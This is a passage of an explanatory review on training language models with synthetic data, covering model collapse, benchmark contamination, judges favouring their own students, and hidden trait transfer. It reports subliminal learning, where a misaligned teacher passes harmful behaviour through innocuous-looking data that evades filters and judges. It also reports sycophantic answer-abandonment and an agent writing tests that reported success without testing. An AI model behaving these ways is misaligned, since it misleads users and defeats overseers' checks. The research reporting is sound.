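Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They cut WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into blocks of 64 tokens and fine-tuned the model on them. The fine-tuned model wrote the 64 tokens after every block, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote another. The published examples run to generation 9, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times.

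Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. With no original data in later generations, performance got worse. Shumailov and colleagues give the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe the plot in an earlier version of the paper as showing an increase, a partial recovery and then a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

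The text deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph about architecture. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help, and it doubled the perplexity. Over the generations, the models wrote more text to which the first model assigned a very high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

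The experiment is a rather harsh test because the models generated text by beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations instead of sampling at random, and so discards variety faster than in the Gaussian calculation. But the decline happened even though the prompts were real Wikipedia text in every generation. Starting every conversation from a real textbook passage may therefore not be enough to prevent a similar decline.

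### Adding data instead of replacing it

In the harshest version of the experiment, each new dataset replaced the previous one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the earlier data and adding the new text to it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size for the next one. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic.)

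The table gives the loss on test stories. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1.0 the model samples tokens according to its own probabilities, and at 0.3 it strongly favours likely tokens.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, data added | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
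| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million parameters | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Replacing the data raised GPT-2's perplexity from about 6 to about 18 after ten generations. With low-temperature sampling, perplexity was above 300 by the fourth generation. When new data was added to the old instead of replacing it, the loss fell slightly, possibly because the larger datasets also meant more training steps. More data can't explain the whole difference between adding and replacing, though, because a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate still raised GPT-2's loss to 2.18 by the fourth generation.

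The same pattern appeared with a model that generates three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. With images of faces, adding new data to the old only slowed the decline. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories mostly disappeared. Keeping old data can therefore hold down the average error while rarer details are still lost.

#### Why the error stays bounded

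Linear regression shows why the two methods differ. Suppose a measurement $y$ depends on $d$ inputs through true weights $w^*$, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each generation produces a batch of $T$ examples with the same inputs but new noise. Fitting batch $i$ recovers the weights that generated it plus an error $e_i$ caused by the noise. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, the expected squared size of this error is

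$$A = \mathbb{E}\lVert e_i \rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

When each batch replaces the last, model $n$ learns only from model $n-1$. It inherits all the earlier errors and adds its own:

$$\hat{w}_n = \hat{w}_{n-1} + e_n = w^* + e_1 + e_2 + \cdots + e_n$$

The errors are independent and average zero, so their expected squares add up to $nA$. The total grows without limit.

When the batches accumulate, model $n$ learns from all $n$ of them. The inputs are the same in every batch, so the combined fit is the average of the separate fits. The first $n-1$ fits average to $\hat{w}_{n-1}$, and the newest batch alone would give $\hat{w}_{n-1} + e_n$. Therefore

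$$\hat{w}_n = \frac{(n-1)\hat{w}_{n-1} + (\hat{w}_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = \hat{w}_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

The error from generation $i$ now has a weight of only $1/i$, and its square has a weight of $1/i^2$. The expected total is

$$A\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}A \approx 1.64A$$

The next table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column covers purely synthetic datasets that grow by one batch each generation. For these, the sum is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$, which has no upper limit.

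| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced, with a growing dataset | Data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

By generation 100, the original data make up only 1% of the accumulated dataset, yet the error has risen by less than two-thirds. The original data still matter because every later batch derives from them.

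### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They found that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They also used linear regression, but with one mixture of real and synthetic data instead of a series of generations. If $N$ is the total number of examples and $p$ the synthetic share, the error for large $N$ is approximately

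$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + p^2c^2$$

Here $c^2$ measures how much the rule behind the synthetic answers differs from the true one. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't. The only ways to lower the second term are to reduce the synthetic share or improve the synthetic data.

But the floor can be very low. For example, if $\sigma^2 = 1$, $d = 100$ and $c^2 = 1$, the second term is 0.0001 with 1% synthetic data. At 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.01, so the synthetic data add little to the error. At a million examples, the two terms are equal, and the error is twice what real data alone would give. With half the data synthetic, the floor is 0.25, and adding more real and synthetic data in the same proportions won't lower it.

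The two results differ mainly in what they assume about the mistakes. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a mismatch that stays the same however much data there is. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each model's mistakes come only from random noise in a limited sample, and that larger batches make them smaller. They also count only error that grows without limit as collapse, while Dohmatob and colleagues include error that levels off above the error from real data. Both results can be true because error can stay bounded while remaining above the error from real data.

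Scientific conversations written by a model probably contain both random and systematic mistakes. The teacher model's scattered slips behave like random noise, while an error it makes regularly, such as suggesting sodium borohydride to reduce esters, is a fixed mismatch of the kind Dohmatob and colleagues assume.

Their evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. They trained GPT-2 models on simple stories mixed with stories written by another GPT-2. The synthetic stories slowed improvement, but the plateau they expected was not observed. When trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 30 billion tokens and worse beyond that.

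Researchers disagree about what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, variance that shrinks to zero and the loss of rare cases. When one image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, one group described this as collapse and another as avoiding collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that developers can easily avoid the most catastrophic versions because they don't normally delete all their real data. They take the loss of rare cases more seriously, which is probably the right priority for a scientific assistant.

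### A large test of one round

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested synthetic data at a much larger scale, though for only one generation. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in a clear encyclopaedic style, web pages rewritten as conversational questions and answers, and new textbook chapters based on sampled web material.

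Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on ordinary web text. But a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. The best share of encyclopaedic rewrites was about 30%. The best share of question-and-answer rewrites fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones.

The invented textbooks did much worse. Training on them alone gave a notably higher loss, and in small runs the best share of textbook data was often below 5%. A likely reason is that a rewritten page takes its facts and range of subjects from a real source, while a new chapter depends more on the generator. The textbooks therefore probably have a larger mismatch, in Dohmatob and colleagues' terms. This supports grounding scientific conversations in real texts, but Kang and colleagues did not test full dialogues,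 and they measured loss rather than factual accuracy.

The web text was also unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rewriting may have come from cleaning it up. Rewrites by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 made better training data than those by the 3-billion version, but rewrites by the 70-billion version were no better than the 8-billion version's and sometimes worse.

### Several models learning from each other

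Most research on repeated training follows one model and its descendants. But a developer may train a student model on the output of several teachers, which may themselves have learned from other models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second learns from the first's output. Real data and models that no longer change both count as stable sources.

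Under their rule, a model collapses if it keeps learning but receives nothing from a stable source, even indirectly. Any model that can be reached by following the arrows out of a collapsing model also collapses. Collapse here means that a model's error eventually grows without limit relative to the error from the same amount of real data.

A model can collapse even if it regularly trains on real data. In one example, three models learn only from each other, and a fourth learns from real data and from one of the three. The fourth model also collapses, even if most of its data are real. In another example, a frozen model sits at the top of a chain of students. If the top model is instead trained on the output of one of the students, every model in the chain collapses.

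These mathematical results describe infinitely many rounds of training, mostly for regression and similar methods, and assume that the datasets don't grow too quickly. They don't imply that a chatbot will fail after two or three generations. A stable source can still be inaccurate, because a frozen teacher model can repeat the same false claim in every round and its students will keep learning it.

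### When scientific dialogue becomes a loop

TutorChat, ChemLLM and EMSDialog each used a single pass, so their teachers would count as stable sources in Wu and colleagues' network. Even so, in the regression example, a student fitted to one synthetic batch has twice its teacher's error, which *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) notes was already known in statistics. With ten times as many synthetic examples, the student's error would be only about 10% higher than the teacher's. Generating more conversations reduces the error from limited sampling but does not correct the teacher's own mistakes.

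The single pass becomes a loop when the model that writes the next dataset has trained on text from the student. A developer can start a loop by making a student the next teacher, or by training a new version of an assistant on conversations with the old one, since the old model wrote half of each conversation. Students' conversations may also end up on the web, and a later teacher may train on them.

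Textbooks would protect some parts of a conversation better than others. If every generation returns to the same chapter on acids and bases, the definitions and equations have a stable source, but the simulated student's questions and mistakes and the teacher's choice of examples do not. A developer could therefore end up with conversations that are still mostly accurate but ask the same few questions about every chapter. None of these experiments ran such a loop on scientific conversations, so the speed of the decline is unknown.

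It is safest to keep the source texts, any real conversations and the first synthetic dataset, and to add new conversations to them. If possible, the same frozen teacher should write each addition. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, recommend watching for fewer distinct word sequences and for a drop in performance on rare subjects, which tends to come early. An average test score could miss both changes.

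### When selected answers improve a model

Self-training also feeds a model its own output, but it can work if something other than the model decides which answers to keep. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a verifier. The verifier may be a person, a stronger model or a comparison with known answers, and it supplies information that the model lacks.

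In their regression example, the verifier has its own estimate of the weights, $\theta_c$. It accepts a synthetic example only if the answer is close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts. The accepted examples are therefore closer to the verifier's estimate than the model's raw output is, and training on them pulls the model's weights $\hat{\theta}_k$ towards $\theta_c$. After $k$ rounds,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{\theta}_k - \theta_c \rVert^2 \leq \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{\theta}_0 - \theta_c \rVert^2 + \text{sampling noise}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

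The first term on the right shrinks every round, and the noise also disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. But the model converges to the verifier's estimate, which may not be correct. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence without changing that estimate. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model can improve at first and then stop improving or get worse.

Yi and colleagues saw early gains with real data too. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then on its own images for 40 rounds. In each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits selected the most realistic 10% of the images. The generator reached 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 digits. Without a verifier, the images degraded badly. With weak verifiers, quality plateaued early or declined.

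They also had a 135-million-parameter language model summarise news articles for 15 rounds. Each round, they kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model's score rose and then levelled off. Without selection, it fluctuated around the starting level. The outside information came from the human summaries, and a developer who has such summaries could also train on them directly. Selection is more useful when checking an answer takes less work than writing one.

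A made-up example shows how this would work for a chemistry assistant. Suppose 60% of its answers are correct, 35% contain ordinary errors, and 5% contain a misconception that the verifier shares. The verifier accepts 90% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary errors and 90% of answers with the shared misconception. If each new model exactly reproduces the mix of accepted answers, the shares change as follows:

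| Answers | At the start | After one round | After two rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 87.1% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary errors | 35% | 5.6% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Shared misconception | 5% | 7.3% | 7.6% | 7.7% |

Accuracy rises quickly, but the misconception becomes more common because nothing removes it. If the verifier accepted every kind of answer equally often, no column would change. Selection also can't help with a question the model never answers correctly, because there is no correct answer to keep.

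Model-written scientific conversations are therefore most promising as training data when they can be checked independently, for example against a reaction record or by a program that repeats a calculation. Asking the same model to approve its own explanations adds much less, because it is likely to accept the same errors it tends to make.

Filtering with even a good verifier can narrow the range of topics. Yi and colleagues selected the best images of each digit separately because the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated. A developer could similarly keep the best conversations about each textbook chapter instead of the best overall.

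## Leakage of test questions and of judges' preferences

Developers usually evaluate generated data by the student's test scores, but these can rise without the student becoming a better assistant. One cause is contamination, in which the training conversations contain the test questions or close paraphrases of them. Another is preference leakage, in which the judge that grades the student gives higher scores to text resembling the teacher's.

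### How test questions enter the data

Sometimes the source text and the test overlap. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this overlap for PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions. Each question comes from the title of an article in the PubMed database, and the answer comes from the conclusion of that article's abstract. A developer who generates conversations from PubMed abstracts could easily give the student model the answers without looking at the test.

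A teacher model that trained on a test may also leak the test's questions into the conversations it writes, perhaps in new words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic logic puzzles word for word in the training data of Olmo 3. Olmo's developers have since corrected this.

Training on exact copies of test questions can inflate scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six mathematics and science tests. The model averaged 53.3 on those tests, compared with 42.5 when it was trained on 15,000 ordinary examples instead.

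A program can find exact copies by looking for matching words. A common filter removes any training text that shares 13 consecutive words with a test question. Paraphrases escape it easily. Suppose a physics test contains this question:

> You throw a ball straight up from the ground at 20 m/s. Ignoring air resistance, how many seconds pass before it lands?

In a generated conversation, the simulated student asks:

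> If I launch a stone vertically with a speed of 20 m/s and drag is negligible, when does it hit the ground again?

The test question and its paraphrase have the same answer, $2v/g = 2 \times 20/9.8$, or about 4.1 seconds. The test question contains ten sequences of 13 words, none of which appears in the paraphrase. The longest sequences the two questions share are "20 m/s" and "the ground". A filter that matched sequences this short would also remove any passage that mentions the ground. The question can be even harder to detect in a conversation, where the speed may be given in one turn and the landing asked about in another.

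### Searching for paraphrases

Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, searched by meaning for training questions that paraphrased test questions. They used embeddings to find the five test questions most similar to each training question, and Llama 3.3-70B then compared each pair. They removed a training question if the model judged any of its pairs to be paraphrases.

The last step matters because similar questions can have different answers, as with the earlier questions about why ice and oil float. In a search of programming problems, Spiesberger and colleagues found that only 60–85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates.

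Fan and colleagues applied their method to four science datasets and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each one before and after the removal. The developers of the first three datasets had already filtered them by word sequences.

| Dataset | Questions removed | Share of dataset | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCP-116K | 19,000 | 7% | 55.31 | 53.68 |
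| NaturalReasoning | 66,000 | 6% | 57.13 | 57.44 |
| Nemotron-Science | 164,000 | 27% | 56.60 | 56.15 |
| TextbookReasoning | 77,000 | 11% | 58.57 | 58.33 |

Fan and colleagues extracted the questions in TextbookReasoning from 12,800 university textbooks. The filter for overlap with test questions removed about a quarter of the questions in biology and medicine, but only 4% in mathematics.

These shares are surprisingly large compared with the small changes in score. The leaked questions may have helped very little, or Llama may have wrongly flagged many questions on standard topics. A drop in score doesn't prove contamination either, because the filter also removes useful training questions. The strongest sign of inflation here is SCP-116K's modest loss of 1.6 points.

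Counting shared word sequences gives much lower rates. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) looked for ten-word overlaps in web pages that models had rewritten and flagged at most 0.057% of documents. The rewritten text had 735 flagged documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 for the original pages. Rewriting changes the wording, so the count would probably fall even if every test question survived in a new form. The paper nonetheless treats the result as reassuring.

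Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for such survivors. They found at least one duplicate in meaning for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they reproduced, including those of several AI companies, removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They used a broad definition, counting a training problem as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. The 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds, because any large collection of code will contain exercises like MBPP's, such as flattening a nested list.

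They also tested paraphrases by replacing 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with reworded versions of 125 questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data, even on 125 other MuSR questions that had no duplicates in training. Testing a student model on held-back questions from the same test may therefore not reveal the leakage. The effect depends on the test, however, and training on paraphrased logic puzzles barely raised scores.

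Some developers now combine several ways of searching for leaked test questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) counts shared sequences of 8 and 13 words, compares embeddings of short overlapping pieces of text, and has Claude Opus 4.6 judge the suspicious pairs. In fine-tuning data, it checks only the user's turns, so it would miss a test question asked by the assistant, as may well happen in tutoring conversations.

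Combined methods still make mistakes. Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, tested detectors on synthetic data that resembled test questions in meaning but not in wording. Existing detectors scored 0.17 to 0.49 and Mehta's four-level method scored 0.76, on a scale where 1 means no missed questions and no false alarms.

If any question generated from a record matches a test question, *TrajLong* (2026) discards the record and everything generated from it, because the filter may have missed other leaked questions from the same record. For textbook conversations, this would mean dropping the chapter and all its dialogues, which wastes data but is safer than deleting one turn.

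### Training without the suspect texts

To find out whether a leaked question affected the score, a developer can train a second model without the suspect material, as Chevalier and colleagues did for TutorChat. Their training dialogues already excluded the chapters behind TutorEval, but other chapters from the same books remained and could have contained the same definitions and examples. The researchers removed every textbook used in TutorEval from TutorChat-STEM and retrained the model. The TutorEval score went from 47.8 to 50.4, and the closed-book score from 48.2 to 47.8.

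If the student had depended heavily on those books, both scores should have fallen. The result therefore rules out a large contribution from dialogues about neighbouring chapters. Removing relevant books is unlikely to have improved the student by 2.6 points, so the rise is probably ordinary variation between training runs. Variation of that size could hide a leak worth a point or two.

The control doesn't rule out other forms of leakage. Different textbooks on the same subject may explain it in nearly the same way. The base model had probably also trained on many of the chapters, since its training data included OpenWebMath, and such web collections often include LibreTexts. But this earlier exposure can't easily explain TutorChat's lead over UltraChat, because both student models started from the same base model.

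Even when a book was removed from the student's data, GPT-4, the teacher, may still have used knowledge of it when writing a dialogue about another book. That possibility matters little for TutorEval, because a tutor is supposed to know what textbooks say and the researchers wrote the test questions themselves. It matters more for GSM8K and MATH, whose questions had been public since 2021.

Checking the student's data may not be enough, as an extreme experiment shows. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) deliberately trained a teacher on the questions and answers of GPQA Diamond, then used it to train a student on different questions, taken from medical exams. The student, a tiny version of BERT, an older model, scored 73.9% on GPQA Diamond. Without the contaminated teacher, it scored 25.8%, about what guessing would give.

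Searching the student's training questions would not have revealed the leak, because none of them came from GPQA. But this student learned to match the teacher's numerical scores for each answer option, which carry information that ordinary text does not. Generative students gained less, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama reached 39.4%. Later work on subliminal learning found that hidden traits can also pass through generated text, but it is unknown whether test answers pass through scientific conversations this way.

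### When the judge favours a teacher's students

Even with a clean test, the grader can inflate the score. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges with three kinds of relationship to the teacher:

- *Same model.* One model writes the training data and grades the student.
- *Inheritance.* One of the two models learned from the other, or from its output.
- *Same family.* They are different versions or sizes of one model, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

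In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate student model on each set of answers, starting from base models with no instruction training. They then compared the students in pairs on two sets of general chat questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the teachers as judges.

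Let $W_{ij}$ be the percentage of comparisons that teacher $i$'s student wins when teacher $j$ is the judge. The average for that student across the two judges is $A_i = (W_{ii} + W_{ij})/2$, and $A_j$ is the same for the other student. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

For example, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the AlpacaEval comparisons when GPT-4o judged, but only 36.8% when Gemini did, for an average of 45.95%. Gemini's student won the rest: 63.2% when Gemini judged and 44.9% when GPT-4o did, for an average of 54.05%. Each student did 9.15 points better than its average when its own teacher judged. The score is the mean of $9.15/45.95$ and $9.15/54.05$, or 18.4%.

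| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students: Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Qwen-2.5-14B students: Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but every large score in this table involves Gemini. It's also impossible to tell from the score which judge is biased, because one very biased judge and one fair one could produce the same score as two moderately biased ones. When three people compared answers to 100 of the questions, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students and Llama the least.

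The bias depended on how closely the judge and teacher were related. These tests all used Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and the scores are averages over both sets of questions.

| Relationship | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The teachers judge their own students | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | The students write data for new students, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance | The same, using different prompts | 22.3% |
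| Same family, similar version | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judge | 2.8% |

The inheritance results mean that a developer can't avoid the bias by placing another model between teacher and student. The score also rose as the teacher's answers made up more of the training data, with no clear safe level. The score was only 5.2% with preference optimisation, in which the teacher chose between answers that the student had written, so the student never had to copy the teacher's wording.

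Much of the bias seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on writing and programming. For a scientific assistant, the risk is therefore greater when a judge grades explanations than when it grades calculations.

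*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. It found that judges gave tokens in answers from their own model family about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Accounting for this familiarity reduced the measured family bias by 61%. Fine-tuning makes the teacher's wording more probable for the student, so the student's answers should also look familiar to the teacher.

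Newer models show a related bias towards their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked the same answer. The gap was about half as large in simulated consultations. Detailed scoring criteria did not remove the gap.

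Evidence about whole model families is more mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families after controlling for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used one GPT judge and one Gemini judge and found no consistent advantage for models from the judge's own family.

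Some apparent bias is also measurement error. In *PADMÉ* (2026), differences that looked like self-preference mostly reflected how hard each model's work was to judge. Awuni and colleagues found that the obvious measure of family bias mainly captured which family wrote better answers. When they instead compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers, all four families tested showed a bias, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

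### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to use a judge from another model family, as *CollabSciReM* did, but this doesn't guarantee independence. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts came to favour GPT-4's answers. Developers often can't check whether a judge was trained on another model's verdicts because companies rarely publish their training data.

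Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Using five judges takes five times as many judgements, and comparing answers in pairs doubles that number because each pair must be judged in both orders. Order is a bigger problem than family bias: in Awuni and colleagues' experiment, swapping two answers reversed the winner 55% of the time.

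Li and colleagues found that warning a judge against bias did not make it more impartial. With GPT-4 as the judge, they measured how much more often its errors favoured its own student models than their rivals. The difference was 17.8 points without the warning and 18.3 with it. Correcting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

Human graders have no teacher model to favour, and for TutorChat they confirmed most of the gain measured with GPT-4 as the judge. But they are expensive and often disagree. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two graduate-level researchers gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons, so confirming a small improvement would take many more grades.

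Checking answers by rule removes the judge only if a program applies the rule. Pombal and colleagues asked language models a factual question, whether code had passed particular tests. When code had failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5 had written the code. Some of this difference may come from shared error rather than favouritism, since the reasoning that produced a faulty program could also lead the judge to accept it.

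The checking program must also be verified. In *K2-Horizon*, an agent that wrote both coding tasks and their tests often produced scripts that reported success without testing anything.

Grading by fixed rules also limits what a test can measure. A program can check whether an answer gives the correct landing time of 4.1 seconds, but not whether the explanation would help a confused student. A model can also learn the format of a test instead of the science. After removing suspected leaks, Fan and colleagues trained a model on Nemotron-Science, a mostly multiple-choice dataset. It scored 62.9 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, but 23.4 on SciBench, which requires calculations. The standard version of the same model scored 56.2 on MMLU-Pro and 43.0 on SciBench.

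None of these ways of grading helps if the student has already been trained on the questions. A developer then needs questions written after the teacher and the student's base model finished training. *RxnOptBench* (2026) takes 4,773 chemistry questions from papers first published in 2025. Its developers don't promise that the test is free of contamination, because companies don't always disclose when their training data end. New questions also take work to write, and they stop being new once later models train on them. Scores on them can't be compared directly with scores on older questions.

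TutorEval combined new questions with human grading in 2024. A developer who uses it with a 2026 teacher model no longer benefits from the questions being new, because they have been public for more than two years.

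## Transfer of hidden traits and private information

A student model can also learn traits from its teacher that science tests would not detect. Some, such as the teacher's phrasing or a habit of agreeing with the user, are easy to see in the student's answers. Others leave no readable trace in the training conversations. If the conversations came from patient records or unpublished papers, the student may also learn private facts.

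### Style, agreement and the teacher's name

In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's writing. Shared word sequences were unreliable evidence. Grammar worked better, because students kept their teacher's typical patterns of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Students also copy how long their teacher reasons, according to *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026). Its strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student, and a mid-ranked teacher produced the best one.

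A model can learn a tendency to agree with the user even when no training example shows it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 factual questions that the models could answer correctly, then told them their answers were wrong. Olmo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference optimisation. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the assistant wrongly giving in.

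The cause seems to be the choice of teachers. In about half of the pairs, the better answer came from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, so a model trained to prefer its answers apparently learned this habit too. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the better and worse labels reduced this to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples made little difference.

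Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase. This complicates the advice from the TurnWise experiments, where preference optimisation protected the student's old skills. Some of the preference pairs in those experiments also came from a large and a small Qwen 3 model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that individual preference examples were not consistently more sycophantic than individual fine-tuning examples, but measuring examples individually could miss a signal spread thinly over a whole dataset.

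A student model may learn to call itself by its teacher's name. Many of the models that wrote training data for *K2-Horizon* call themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. The developers therefore scan the assistant's turns and the system prompt, which gives the model its general instructions, and reject any record that contains such a claim. They don't scan the user's turns, since a user may reasonably ask about another model.

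They also check for references to instructions that don't exist. In one snapshot of their synthetic data, 9.2% of examples mentioned a "desired oververbosity" level that nobody had set. A student model trained on these examples would learn to follow instructions its user never gave.

A model that names the wrong developer gives only weak evidence about where its training data came from. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, questioned 16 models indirectly, for example by asking who a future museum exhibit would name as their developer. The share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from 0% to 82%, and most of these claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A model could have learned those names from web pages, and some of the prompts invited role-play. A correct answer is also weak evidence. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found that instruction training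 greatly reduces such mistakes, so a developer can remove the wrong name and leave other habits learned from the teacher model in place.

### Subliminal learning

All of these habits are visible in the student's answers, and most are visible in the training data too. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a trait can also pass through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Their main experiment had five steps:

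1. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued short lists of numbers.
3. A program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format.
4. They fine-tuned the original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists.
5. They asked this student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

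The experiment appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named that same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone does not explain the result.

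Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher, a model that gave harmful answers after they fine-tuned it on insecure computer code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still learned to give harmful answers.

Hidden traits also transferred when the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless, but students of the misaligned teacher still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not. Checking final answers and having a judge read the reasoning would therefore not have protected a developer from this transfer. Language models could not reliably find the hidden trait in the data when asked to, and the researchers found no sign of it by reading examples.

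### Why a shared starting point matters

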